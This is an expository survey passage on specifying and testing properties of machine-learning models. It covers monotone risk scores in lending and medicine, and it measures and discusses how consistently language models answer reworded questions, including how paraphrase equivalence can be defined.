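Other methods leave the network unrestricted and change the training, commonly by adding a penalty whenever the slope for a chosen feature is negative at one of the training records. This discourages violations near the data but does not rule them out elsewhere. In 2020 Xingchao Liu and colleagues combined the penalty with a complete check of the slopes. They strengthen the penalty and retrain until the network passes. Sartor and colleagues point out that such checks can require too much computation to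 be practical.

Sartor and colleagues compared their design with these and other methods on several data sets, including COMPAS, where the model had to be monotone in 4 of the 13 features, and a set of loan records, where it had to be monotone in 5 of 28. The table shows the test accuracy of some of these methods.

| Method | COMPAS | Loan default |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees with monotone constraints (XGBoost) | 68.5% | 63.7% |
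| Training with a check (Liu and colleagues) | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| Weights of zero or more, sigmoid units | 69.3% | 65.2% |
| Minimum and maximum of linear functions | 67.8% | 64.9% |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5% | 65.4% |

The differences are small, and the simple network with sigmoid units comes within 0.2 percentage points of the best result on both data sets. The newer design made more difference on a heart-disease data set, where it classified 94% of cases correctly, compared with 89% for the simple network. The comparison does not include a network without a monotonicity requirement, so these results do not show how the requirement itself affects accuracy. The 74% that Christakis and colleagues reached on COMPAS cannot serve as that baseline, because their models predict three levels of risk and the task may differ in other ways too.

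*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) describes Max-Monotone Networks, which take the minimum over several branches. One branch starts from the largest input, and each of the others starts from the largest of several linear functions. Each branch then passes its result through a small monotone network. The paper proves that these networks can approximate any continuous monotone function whose slopes are bounded.

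Monotonicity in all inputs also makes a network's other properties easier to verify. Within any box of inputs, the lowest output is at the corner where every input is smallest, and the highest is at the opposite corner. The local robustness check in an earlier section needed branch and bound to find the exact range of the small network when both inputs vary from 0.4 to 0.6. Since that network is monotone there, two runs are enough to find the range, with a minimum of 0.8 at (0.4, 0.4) and a maximum of 1.2 at (0.6, 0.6).

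### Monotone scores in banking

*Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) describes how lenders apply the monotonicity requirement. Raising any exposure (a quantity such as an unpaid balance) in a customer's history must never lower the risk score. This requirement is a norm, not a finding about the data, so a model that violates it is inadmissible however accurate it is. Lenders usually comply by summarising the history in monotone statistics, such as averages and maxima over fixed periods, and feeding these to decision trees with monotone constraints. The whole pipeline is monotone if each stage is.

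Tan replaces the fixed summaries with learned ones. The simplest version of the model reads a history one month at a time and updates a level, which equals the new balance plus a fixed fraction of the previous level, and a maximum, which is the highest balance so far. With a fraction of one half, balances of 10, 40 and 20 give levels of 10, 45 and 42.5 and a maximum of 40. If the first balance had been 30, the final level would be 47.5 and the maximum still 40. Raising any month's balance cannot lower the final level or the maximum, so a score that rises with both is monotone in the whole history.

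Tan found that learned summaries gave no benefit when the model also had a large set of unconstrained conventional features. They helped most when the model could use only summaries that an auditor can check, but even then they recovered only about 5% of the accuracy lost to that restriction. In a companion study on artificial data, the monotonicity constraint lowered AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter, by less than 0.0017. This was a mild test because the artificial data satisfied the constraint. In real data, the constraint excludes useful information, including trends and the time since a customer last exceeded a limit.

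Monotonicity can conflict with judgments based on trends. Suppose one customer's balance has fallen from 90 to 50, and another's has risen from 10 to 50. A lender might well worry more about the second customer. But the first customer's balance was at least as high at both times, so a monotone score must rate the first customer as at least as risky.

Tan links the monotonicity requirement to two American guidance documents on model risk management, SR 11-7 from the Federal Reserve and OCC 2011-12 from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Tan writes in one place that they make monotonicity a governance requirement, and in another that they require models to be sound, explainable and open to challenge, with monotone scores being a standard way to meet this requirement. The second reading is more plausible, since the guidance covers all kinds of bank models, many of which have no feature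 with an obvious direction. Wurm also states that regulation imposes monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of medicine, but does not cite a rule.

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, contains a clearer example of a legal rule about order. A statistically sound scoring system may use an applicant's age, but it must not give applicants aged 62 or older a less favourable value for age than it gives the younger age group it favours most. This rule relates two runs of the system on the same application with different ages. It does not require monotonicity in age, because the system may rank the younger groups in any order.

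### Comparisons between people who could not exist

Monotonicity compares records that differ only in the chosen features. But features often depend on each other, so changing one alone can produce a record that no real person could have. The COMPAS data used by Christakis and colleagues have one entry for whether a person has reoffended and another for whether they have reoffended violently. If a test switches off only the first entry for someone with both, the new record describes a person who has reoffended violently but has not reoffended.

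A record can also be possible but describe a different person from the one the tester had in mind. The German Credit data include the size of a loan, its length and the monthly instalment as a share of disposable income. Suppose someone borrows 2,000 over 20 months and the instalments take 10% of their disposable income. Ignoring interest, they pay 100 a month, so that income is 1,000. If we double the loan and leave the other features fixed, the instalment is 200 and still takes 10%, so the income must be 2,000. The second record therefore describes someone who earns twice as much, and approving only the larger loan may be sensible. Some of the decision tree's 122.3 violations for loan size may be of this kind.

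The remedy is to change linked features together. To test whether a larger loan is harder for the same person to get, we have to raise the instalment share along with the loan. In NOMOS, this takes an extra line in the specification. Wurm's 2025 paper covers a more general type of order, in which several weighted sums of the features must not fall. For example, we could require that the risk not fall if neither the number of felonies nor the total number of offences falls. This rule applies when a felony replaces a misdemeanour. Ordinary monotonicity does not compare the two records, because one count rises and the other falls.

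### Asthma and pneumonia

Sometimes the data contradict the requirement for good reason. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a project from the 1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One of the models learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

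The pattern correctly predicted deaths under the existing treatment, but using it to decide who could go home would have been dangerous, because patients at home do not get the intensive care that kept their risk low. The requirement "asthma must not lower the risk" is therefore wrong for predicting deaths under the existing treatment but right for deciding who can go home, even with the same model and data.

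Building the requirement into the model removes the pattern but does not supply the missing information. Suppose 10% of patients have asthma, and 8% of them die in the data, compared with 11% of other patients, but 20% of asthma patients would die without intensive care. A monotone model with asthma as its only feature cannot give asthma patients a lower risk than others, so its best fit gives everyone the average risk, 10.7%. The model satisfies the requirement by ignoring asthma, and it still understates the risk for an asthma patient without intensive care by almost half.

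The constraint also applies only to the feature it names. If the records show which patients use an inhaler, the model can learn that inhaler use lowers the risk. It would then give most asthma patients a low risk again without violating the constraint, which compares only patients with the same inhaler use.

The most accurate model in the original project was a neural network, but the researchers judged it too risky to use on patients. Even if they corrected the effect of asthma, it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. They instead used a less accurate model that doctors could read. A monotonicity test can also miss such patterns, because it checks only the features that somebody thought to test.

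### Text and language models

People also want ratings of text to be monotone. In 794.6 of 5,000 tests, or about one in six, Christakis and colleagues' hotel-review classifier rated a review as more positive after the test added complaints. Adding complaints is less precise than raising a number, because the added text may be mild or may contradict the rest of the review.

The same problem appears when a language model makes bail decisions. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2024), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr found cases in which a language model denied a defendant bail but granted it after they added a felony to the defendant's record. This breaks the same rule that the COMPAS specification sets for felonies, although here the model reads the record as text.

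The monotone designs above don't carry over directly to text, because a text has no numbered feature whose weights a developer could constrain. A developer can instead have the language model extract facts such as the number of felonies and pass them to a separate monotone model. The guarantee then covers only the step from the extracted facts to the predicted risk. If the language model misses a felony in the longer record, the count is wrong and the predicted risk can still fall.

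## How often language models change their answer when a question is reworded

Monotonicity limits how an answer may change when the facts change. But a text can also state the same facts in many ways, and then the answer should not change at all. For a language model, the requirement is:

for all questions x and y: if x and y ask the same thing, then f(x) and f(y) give the same answer.

Giving the same answer to a reworded question is a 2-safety property, so a counterexample consists of two runs. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) gives one from MedGemma-4B, a small medical model that answers questions about X-rays. When asked "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs), the model gave yes a probability above 99.9%. When asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same image, it gave yes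 a probability of about 35% and so answered no.

For the requirements in earlier sections, whether two inputs form a pair and whether their outputs comply can mostly be determined by arithmetic, but for reworded questions both depend on meaning. Researchers write paraphrases by hand or with another language model and then check them, and any faulty paraphrase they miss distorts the result. To make the answers easier to compare, they usually allow only a few possible answers or grade each one as right or wrong.

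### The first measurements

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a data set that later studies still use. It contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, such as which network first showed a television series. A model fills the gap in each sentence, and it should give the same answer for "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on".

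Elazar and colleagues measured consistency only for facts with one right answer. This excludes questions such as which country borders Greece, where two different answers could both be right. They also had the models choose from a list of candidates. With these restrictions, two answers mean the same thing exactly when they are the same word.

The consistency rate is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. If seven of eight wordings produce one answer and the eighth another, 21 of the 28 pairs agree, so the rate is 75%. The most consistent of the seven models, a version of Google's BERT, reached 61.1%. It answered 48.1% of the facts correctly in their standard wording, but only 29.5% in every wording. The rate varied by subject, from 44% for who owns a company or object to 92% for capital cities.

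Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each kind of fact. It is 100% consistent, because its answer doesn't depend on how the question is worded, but only 23.1% accurate. Language models can also be consistent but inaccurate. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that only a minority of models kept the same answer across all paraphrases of a question, and that these models often had low accuracy.

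### The same accuracy with different answers

A model's accuracy can stay the same under rewording while many of its answers change. Suppose a model answers ten questions in two wordings:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |
| New wording | right | right | wrong | wrong | right |

A model can score 80% on ten questions and 80% on reworded versions of them, yet change four of its ten answers. In general, when both accuracies are 80%, anywhere from 0% to 40% of the answers may have changed. When both are 95%, the maximum is 10%, so more accurate models have a lower limit on how inconsistent they can be.

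Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found this pattern in 13 models on four tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, and two automatic checks discarded those that changed the meaning. The models answered without random sampling. Faghih and colleagues compared the grade for the original wording with the most common grade across all wordings. The table shows some of the results.

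| Model and test | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority over wordings | Majority differs from original | Any two wordings differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, competition mathematics | 79.2% | 79.2% | 9.7% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4.1, school mathematics | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, common misconceptions | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, common misconceptions | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |

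On the factual tests, the possible grades are "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". Some of the changes in the last two rows may therefore be from a wrong answer to no answer, which does not affect accuracy. The grades also do not show when a model changes from one wrong answer to another.

Medical and security models can also change their answers when a question is reworded, even when their accuracy barely changes. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports that four systems for answering questions about tissue slides changed 8–23% of their answers under paraphrase, with no detectable change in accuracy. In *SecJev* (2026), which tested security decisions on 14 tasks, models of four sizes gave the same answer to a question and its paraphrase in 95–98% of cases. On one task, however, one model did so in only 77% of cases, although its accuracy changed by only one point.

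### Rewording true theorems

In mathematics it is easier to check that two statements mean the same thing. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, took 103 theorems from Mathlib, a library of proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-4o reworded each theorem in up to eight ways. For example, it turned "√x ≥ 0" into "0 ≤ √x", replaced "prime" with its definition, and changed active sentences into passive ones. Including the originals, there were 760 statements, about seven per theorem.

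Only the original statements have Lean proofs. For the rewordings, an algebra program compared formulas where it could, people checked a sample of the simpler wording changes, and an expert read every rewording that replaced a term with its definition or restated the theorem in other mathematical terms. Thomas and Thomas also checked the rewordings using the nine models they were testing. If at least six models accepted a theorem but rejected one of its rewordings, the rewording was probably faulty.

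The models had to answer only TRUE or FALSE. The consistency rate is the share of theorems that a model calls TRUE in every wording. It averaged 75.0% and ranged from 54.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 83.5% for DeepSeek V3. These two models were much closer in accuracy on the individual statements, at 85.7% and 96.3%.

Despite its name, this rate depends on accuracy as well as consistency. Every theorem is true, so a model gets credit for a theorem only if it answers TRUE to all seven wordings. A model that answers FALSE to all seven is consistent but gets no credit. Each answer can be checked on its own, so the rate measures a set of requirements on single runs. It also magnifies differences in accuracy. If errors were independent, a model with 96% accuracy would get all seven wordings right for 75% of theorems, and one with 86% accuracy for only 35%.

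Thomas and Thomas checked how much of the spread comes from this effect by shuffling each model's right and wrong answers at random among the statements. On an earlier set of 50 theorems, this predicted a gap of 40 points between the best and worst model, compared with a real gap of 32 points. The real rates averaged about nine points higher than the shuffled ones because a model's errors tend to fall on the same theorems.

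A second measure, the conditional inconsistency rate, removes the effect of accuracy. It is the share of theorems accepted by a model in their original wording for which at least one sound rewording changes the answer to FALSE. This measure does compare two runs. In the larger set, every model accepted the original wording of 84 theorems. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer on 35 of these when they were reworded, and DeepSeek V3 did so on 8.

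In one case, GPT-4o agreed that every natural number divides zero, but answered FALSE to "Does zero have every natural number as a divisor?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of the rewordings that swapped the sides of a comparison, while GPT-4o failed none. GPT-4o did worse when a definition replaced a term, so the ranking of the models depends on the kinds of rewording tested.

To test whether rewording also makes models accept false statements, Thomas and Thomas wrote a subtly false version of each of the 50 true theorems, for example by dropping a condition. Rewording was more likely to make Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reject a true theorem than accept a false one. Haiku 4.5 accepted 50% of the true theorems in every wording and rejected 82% of the false versions in every wording. For Sonnet 4.6 the figures were 74% and 86%.

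### Separating rewording from chance

Thomas and Thomas repeated the original prompts to see how often answers change without rewording. They set the temperature, which controls random variation, to zero. The answers almost never changed, so they attributed the differences in answers between wordings to the rewording.

This control does not cover borderline cases, in which a tiny shift in probability flips the most likely answer. Thomas and Thomas therefore also asked for eight answers to each statement at a temperature of 0.7. They counted a change as systematic if at most a quarter of the answers to the rewording were right. Most changes were systematic. Rewording changed Claude Haiku 4.5's answer on 37.5% of the theorems it knew, and systematically on 35.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 12.8% and 10.6%.

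The ranking of the models is less certain. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly differed from the rest, and with 50 theorems the differences among most of the other models are too small to rank them.

### Right answers that the grader misses

Some of the measured sensitivity to rewording comes from how researchers score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, when it was scored by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. When another language model graded the full answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

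A simple program can also be a better grader. On a mathematics test, a program that recognised equivalent formulas gave results as stable as the language model's. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artefact of grading.

The evidence supports this conclusion for accuracy but not for individual answers. People graded the answers to 300 questions, each asked with all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right with some templates and wrong with others. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%.

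Malformed replies can also look like sensitivity to wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests language models that judge other texts, and runs each judging prompt more than once to measure each judge's consistency. One judge, Anthropic's Sonnet, seemed sensitive to a reworded prompt, but 32.7% of its replies were malformed under one wording and 12.2% under the other. *JudgeSense* therefore does not count this result as evidence about wording.

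Scoring by probabilities also depends on how the answer options are worded. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) proposes rewording every option and scoring each by its most probable version. Rewording only the right option would raise scores by 5–9 points, because that option would have more chances to match a phrasing to which the model assigns a high probability.

### Formal statements and confidence

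*Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (Moore and Shah, 2025) tests the effect of wording on answers more complex than a word or a number. Two models translated mathematical statements from English into code for a proof checker. The study compared the original English with new versions that language models had written from the formal statements.

On one set of undergraduate problems, the checker could process Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code without an error on the first attempt 37.5% of the time with the original wording and 45.3% or 47.2% of the time with the new versions. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate fell from 9.7% to 7.3% or 7.0%.

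In one case, the rates were 37.5% and 47.2%, so the result changed for at least 9.7% of the problems. The share could be much higher, since gains and losses cancel out. Code that the checker accepts may also misstate the problem. The new versions come from the formal statements, so they may spell out details that the original leaves implicit, which would make them easier to translate.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's confidence in its answer changes when the question is reworded, using 1,500 facts from ParaRel in two wordings each. When they asked a Qwen reasoning model how likely its answer was to be right, its stated confidence changed by only 0.025 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model claimed to be almost certain nearly every time, so the small change is almost no evidence that its confidence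 is robust to rewording.

Matta and colleagues also measured confidence as the share of 16 sampled replies that agree. Rewording a question changed this share by 0.163 on average. Some of that is chance, since two samples of 16 would differ by about 0.11 on average even if the true share were 80% for both wordings. Chance probably doesn't explain all of it, because in a test on six models the measured sensitivity to wording rose when the number of replies increased from 4 to 16. Asking a Llama model to reason step by step made its confidence more accurate but barely changed its sensitivity to wording (0.498 before, 0.488 after).

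### Newer models and longer reasoning

Larger models change their answers less often, and so do models that reason at length before answering. Faghih and colleagues found both effects in six versions of Qwen 3, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but neither greater size nor longer reasoning eliminated the changes. In the FormInv tests, however, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had a conditional inconsistency rate of 18.4%, higher than the rates of most models that answered directly.

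*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but was consistent across all versions of a question in only 86.6% of cases. GPT-5.4-mini had the same accuracy but was consistent in 60.3% of cases, which rose to 85.4% with reasoning turned on. Most versions were logical rewrites rather than paraphrases. Rewriting a sentence in the passive voice, which changes only the wording, was the easiest change for most models to handle.

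Plain rewording also had little effect in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026). Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same moral verdict on both wordings of at least nine out of ten scenarios, with and without reasoning. Ten scenarios are too few to establish that such changes are rare, since even ten agreements out of ten are compatible with a true rate of change of up to about 26%.

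*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning reduces the effect of wording. It interrupted models during their reasoning and requested an answer in two wordings. The two requests produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% in the final third. Across all positions, the two wordings led to correct answers almost equally often. Early on, the models had probably not settled on an answer, so the wording of the request influenced which one they gave.

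### Training for consistency

The most direct way to make a model consistent is to penalise it during training when its answers to two paraphrases differ. Elazar and colleagues did this by comparing the probabilities that BERT gave to the possible answers, and they combined the penalty with ordinary training on the correct words. They trained on only three kinds of fact, but consistency also improved on 25 others. Without the ordinary training, consistency rose much further, but accuracy fell sharply.

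Sadanandan and Behzadan saw the same collapse in MedGemma. When trained with the penalty alone, the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question about every image, so its answers agreed across all paraphrases. They avoided this by also rewarding correct answers.

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained three small models to restate a question, paraphrase it and check that the answer stays the same. Choi measures inconsistency as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy on a question across three wordings. The test questions came from a set on which one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, had been inconsistent, so the figures do not show how common inconsistency is in general.

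| Training | Inconsistency before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Elazar and colleagues, full method | 41.8% → 36.0% of pairs | 45.6% → 47.4% |
| Elazar and colleagues, without ordinary training | 41.8% → 19.2% of pairs | 45.6% → 16.9% |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan, first set of X-rays | 14.6% → 4.4% of questions | 84.2% → 82.3% |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan, second set of X-rays | 13.6% → 7.8% of questions | 66.4% → 69.4% |
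| Choi, Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 0.22 → 0.16 | 78.1% → 79.8% |
| Choi, Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 0.26 → 0.20 | 73.8% → 68.5% |

When training includes the right answers, accuracy usually stays the same or improves slightly. The fall from 84.2% to 82.3% is a difference of three questions out of 158 and could be chance. The largest loss with such training was Llama-3.1-8B's fall of more than five points in mathematics. The other two models in Choi's study became more accurate in mathematics, although the one from Mistral became slightly less consistent.

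*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) applies a similar penalty to models that score how well a robot follows an instruction. Combining the penalty with the true scores improved consistency and accuracy under three ways of rewording the instructions. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that agree across a group of paraphrases. This worked better than training on fixed example answers when the answers were short and factual.

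A model can also use paraphrases without further training. Faghih and colleagues had seven models write several versions of a question before answering it. On a test of obscure facts, six of the seven gave more correct answers, but mostly because they declined fewer questions. Qwen3 8B's share of correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, while its share of wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3%.

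## Specifying sameness of meaning for reworded questions

Every measurement in the previous section depends on which questions count as rewordings of each other. The requirement's input relation is "x and y ask the same thing", which has no agreed definition. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) lists definitions of a paraphrase that range from texts with the same meaning, to texts with a similar meaning, to texts that only appear in similar contexts.

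The choice of input relation matters because the outputs must be equal. If a model must give equal outputs for each neighbouring pair in a chain of questions, it must also give equal outputs for the first and last (see the section on global robustness), so the input relation should be an equivalence relation. Exact sameness of meaning is one, but it may hold between hardly any two different texts. Near-sameness covers the rewordings people care about, but it is not transitive.

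### Exact sameness

In 1949 the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that no two different words have exactly the same meaning, and that we should speak of degrees of likeness instead. Two years later, in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", W. V. Quine examined a common test that counts two expressions as synonyms if swapping one for the other never turns a true sentence into a false one. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" differ in meaning but pass this test in most sentences, because the same animals have both. They fail it in sentences about necessity, since a creature with a heart necessarily has a heart but does not necessarily have kidneys. Quine objected that this kind of necessity already relies on the idea of truth by meaning, so the test assumes what it was supposed to explain.

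Questions about what people know cause a similar problem. "Hypertension" and "high blood pressure" name the same condition. But if Tom has never heard the word "hypertension", then "Does Tom know that he has hypertension?" and "Does Tom know that he has high blood pressure?" arguably have different answers.

### A chain of near-paraphrases

Here are five questions for a medical chatbot:

1. Is it safe to take ibuprofen every day?
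2. Is it safe to take ibuprofen regularly?
3. Is it safe to take ibuprofen fairly often?
4. Is it safe to take ibuprofen several times a month?
5. Is it safe to take ibuprofen now and then?

Many people would accept each question as a loose rewording of the one before it. But for a healthy adult, the usual advice on question 1 is to ask a doctor, while the answer to question 5 is generally yes. If the chatbot must give the same answer to both questions in every accepted pair, it must give the same answer to questions 1 and 5, and that answer will be wrong for one of them.

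Checking each pair more carefully does not solve this, because no single step turns one question into the other. A checker can reject one of the pairs, say 3 and 4, but that boundary is arbitrary, and the chatbot is then allowed to change its answer only there.

Some researchers extend the chains on purpose. *A Multi-cascaded Model with Data Augmentation for Enhanced Paraphrase Detection* (2019) treats paraphrase as an equivalence relation and creates extra training examples by pairing texts linked through a few intermediate texts. This is an easy way to get more examples if the original pairs match exactly in meaning. With three intermediate texts allowed, the method would also label questions 1 and 5 as paraphrases.

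### Context and purpose

Whether two texts mean the same also depends on who is speaking and why. "Could you close the window?" is a question and "Close the window" is an order, but both usually make the same request. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) treats such pairs as paraphrases. The annotation rules in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) exclude pairs that perform the same speech act but differ in meaning, so they would probably exclude this one.

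Questions can also differ in what they take for granted. "Why did the minister lie?" presupposes an intention to deceive, while "Why did the minister say something untrue?" does not. "It was an honest mistake" could answer the second question but contradicts the presupposition of the first. The best answer can also depend on what the speaker knows. A radiologist who asks about "pleural effusion" and a patient who asks about "fluid around my lungs" should hear the same diagnosis, but the patient may need an explanation that the radiologist does not.

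Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, show how rewording a question can lose its point. They asked Vicuna, an open language model, to rephrase medical questions posted online. For "Where did my period go??", it produced versions about misplacing something, although the writer was presumably worried about a missed period. It turned a question about the chances of dying in one's sleep into "Do you have a good chance of kicking the bucket while snoozing?"

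Whether two questions count as having the same meaning can depend on the purpose of the comparison. Casadio and colleagues were building a filter to detect when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. One user asked whether having emotions would make "you a computer or an actual human". The rewording was the same question about "it" instead of "you". Two annotators rated the sentences as very similar in meaning, but both judged that the rewording no longer belonged in the same category, presumably because it no longer asks about the chatbot.

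### Six substitutes

Since the real relation is unavailable, researchers use substitutes that a person or a program can check. In the table, E(x) is the embedding of the text x.

| Substitute | The requirement compares x and y if | Transitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | both state the same fact using patterns from one set | Yes, if each text belongs to only one set |
| Synonym substitution | replacing words in x with listed synonyms gives y | Not in general |
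| Distance between embeddings | ‖E(x) − E(y)‖ ≤ ε | No |
| Judged mutual entailment | a judge finds that each implies the other | Not in general |
| Same correct answer | the task has the same right answer for both | Yes |
| Graded requirement | always, but answers may differ by up to K times the difference in meaning | Not needed |

**Fixed templates** are sentence patterns that people write and check once, and that the tester fills in with many facts. ParaRel, the data set of Elazar and colleagues, works this way. The results apply only to the wordings in the set. Two patterns can also have the same meaning for most facts but not all. "Ann was born in Norway" and "Ann comes from Norway" usually agree, but not if her family moved away when she was a baby.

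**Synonym substitution** suits verifiers because it produces a finite set of texts. A sentence of ten words with four synonyms each has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, versions. A verifier can cover all of them at once by enclosing the embeddings of each word and its synonyms in a box and propagating interval bounds through the network. But a word's synonyms can differ in meaning. "Hard" can mean "difficult" or "firm", so a synonym list that ignores context would allow "a hard exam" to become "a firm exam".

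A list can also suit one task and not another. Casadio and colleagues cite an earlier finding that replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another. "The hotel is good" follows from "The hotel is good and cheap", but "The hotel is the best" does not. The replacement is harmless for a program that only sorts reviews into positive and negative.

**Distance between embeddings.** This approach uses a region around a sentence's embedding to represent all its rewordings. Such a region may contain no other sentence. A larger region contains more sentences but is harder to verify. *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge* (2022) describes a method that at first could not verify any box-shaped region. After the embeddings were compressed from 384 numbers to 30, it verified two, which contained six and three of the sentences.

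Casadio and colleagues did better with boxes around generated rewordings, like those in the verification competition. They rotated each box to fit its rewordings closely and trained the classifier on the boxes. Their best classifier for medical questions was provably robust in 73% of the boxes, and the proved boxes contained 71% of the generated rewordings. For questions about whether the chatbot is human, both figures were 22%.

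A box can also contain a sentence from another category. Casadio and colleagues found such sentences in at most 3 of 3,400 boxes, but they could only check sentences they had collected or generated.

Whether two texts count as close depends on the network that computes their embeddings. Casadio and colleagues filtered out rewordings whose embeddings differed too much in direction from the original's. With the same cut-off, 67%, 79% or 82% of the same 12,223 rewordings passed, depending on which of three embedding networks was used.

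Under **judged mutual entailment**, two statements mean the same if each implies the other. Both directions are necessary. *Reluctant Paraphrase* (1997) accepts a pair if one sentence is true in every situation where the other is. This one-way test accepts "Ann has a dog" with "Ann has a pet", and "Ann has a pet" with "Ann has a cat", so two rewordings can turn "Ann has a dog" into "Ann has a cat".

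*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses mutual entailment to group a model's answers to a question by meaning. A smaller language model judges whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question, so "Paris" can match "The capital of France is Paris". Its judgments matched human labels for about 93% of the answers on one data set and 95% on another. Agreement fell to 61% when the answering model produced very random text.

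Exact entailment is transitive, but Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their judge's version is not. Their program compares each new answer only with the first member of each group, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose that of ten answers to "When was the bridge built?", three are "around 1900", four are "in the early 1900s" and three are "around 1910". The judge treats "in the early 1900s" as equivalent to each of the other two answers, but does not treat those two as equivalent to each other. If the program starts with "in the early 1900s", all ten answers form one group and the model appears to have no uncertainty. If it starts with "around 1900", it forms one group of seven and one of three.

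For formal mathematics, a program can test whether two statements have the same meaning by searching for a proof that each implies the other. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) uses this test to compare models' formal translations of original and reworded theorems. But any two provable statements imply each other, however unrelated they are, so a perfect prover would find "7 is prime" equivalent to "there are infinitely many primes". The test is therefore informative only if the search is limited, for example to short proofs that use one statement to derive the other.

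**Same correct answer.** This is always an equivalence relation, but it is far too coarse on its own. A model that must give the same answer to any two yes-or-no questions with the same correct answer can only be always right, always wrong, always "yes" or always "no". The requirement becomes one about accuracy, except that it also allows some absurd models. Researchers therefore combine this condition with another. Thomas and Thomas, for example, define equivalent statements as logically equivalent ones with the same truth value, but they only compare rewordings of a single theorem.

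**Graded requirement.** Following Goodman, we can give up sameness of meaning and require that answers differ no more than meanings do. In the ibuprofen example, a model could raise its probability of "yes" from 0.1 to 0.9 in four steps of 0.2. Neighbouring questions would get similar answers, and the two at the ends would get different ones. Someone who sees only the more likely answer would still see it change near the middle of the list.

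*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that score how likely it is that a text was in a model's training data. It requires that paraphrasing the text change the score by less than a fixed tolerance. This guarantees the same verdict only if the score is at least that far from the cut-off, much like the margin conditions for classifiers.

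Their definition of equivalent texts requires that the texts score above a threshold on a similarity measure and that a model trained on one be about as useful as a model trained on the other. Neither condition is transitive. The similarity measure is based on the cosine of the angle between lists of internal features. With a threshold of 0.9, two texts 25 degrees apart would pass, with a similarity of 0.91, but after three such steps in the same direction the similarity could be only 0.26. A graded requirement avoids such thresholds, but it needs a measure of how far apart two meanings are, and there is no agreed one.

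The same idea can apply to a model's internal representations. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, require that paraphrases have representations within ε of each other and that the representations of texts with different meanings stay apart. The second condition rules out a model that satisfies the first by giving every text the same representation. Someone still has to decide which texts are paraphrases.

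### When the checker is wrong

Suppose 8% of the pairs that a study's checker accepts are not true paraphrases. A model changes its answer on 60% of these, often rightly, and on 5% of the true paraphrases. The observed rate of change is:

0.08 × 0.60 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 0.048 + 0.046 = 0.094

The study reports 9.4%, although the true rate is 5%. Slightly more than half of the reported changes come from the checker's mistakes.

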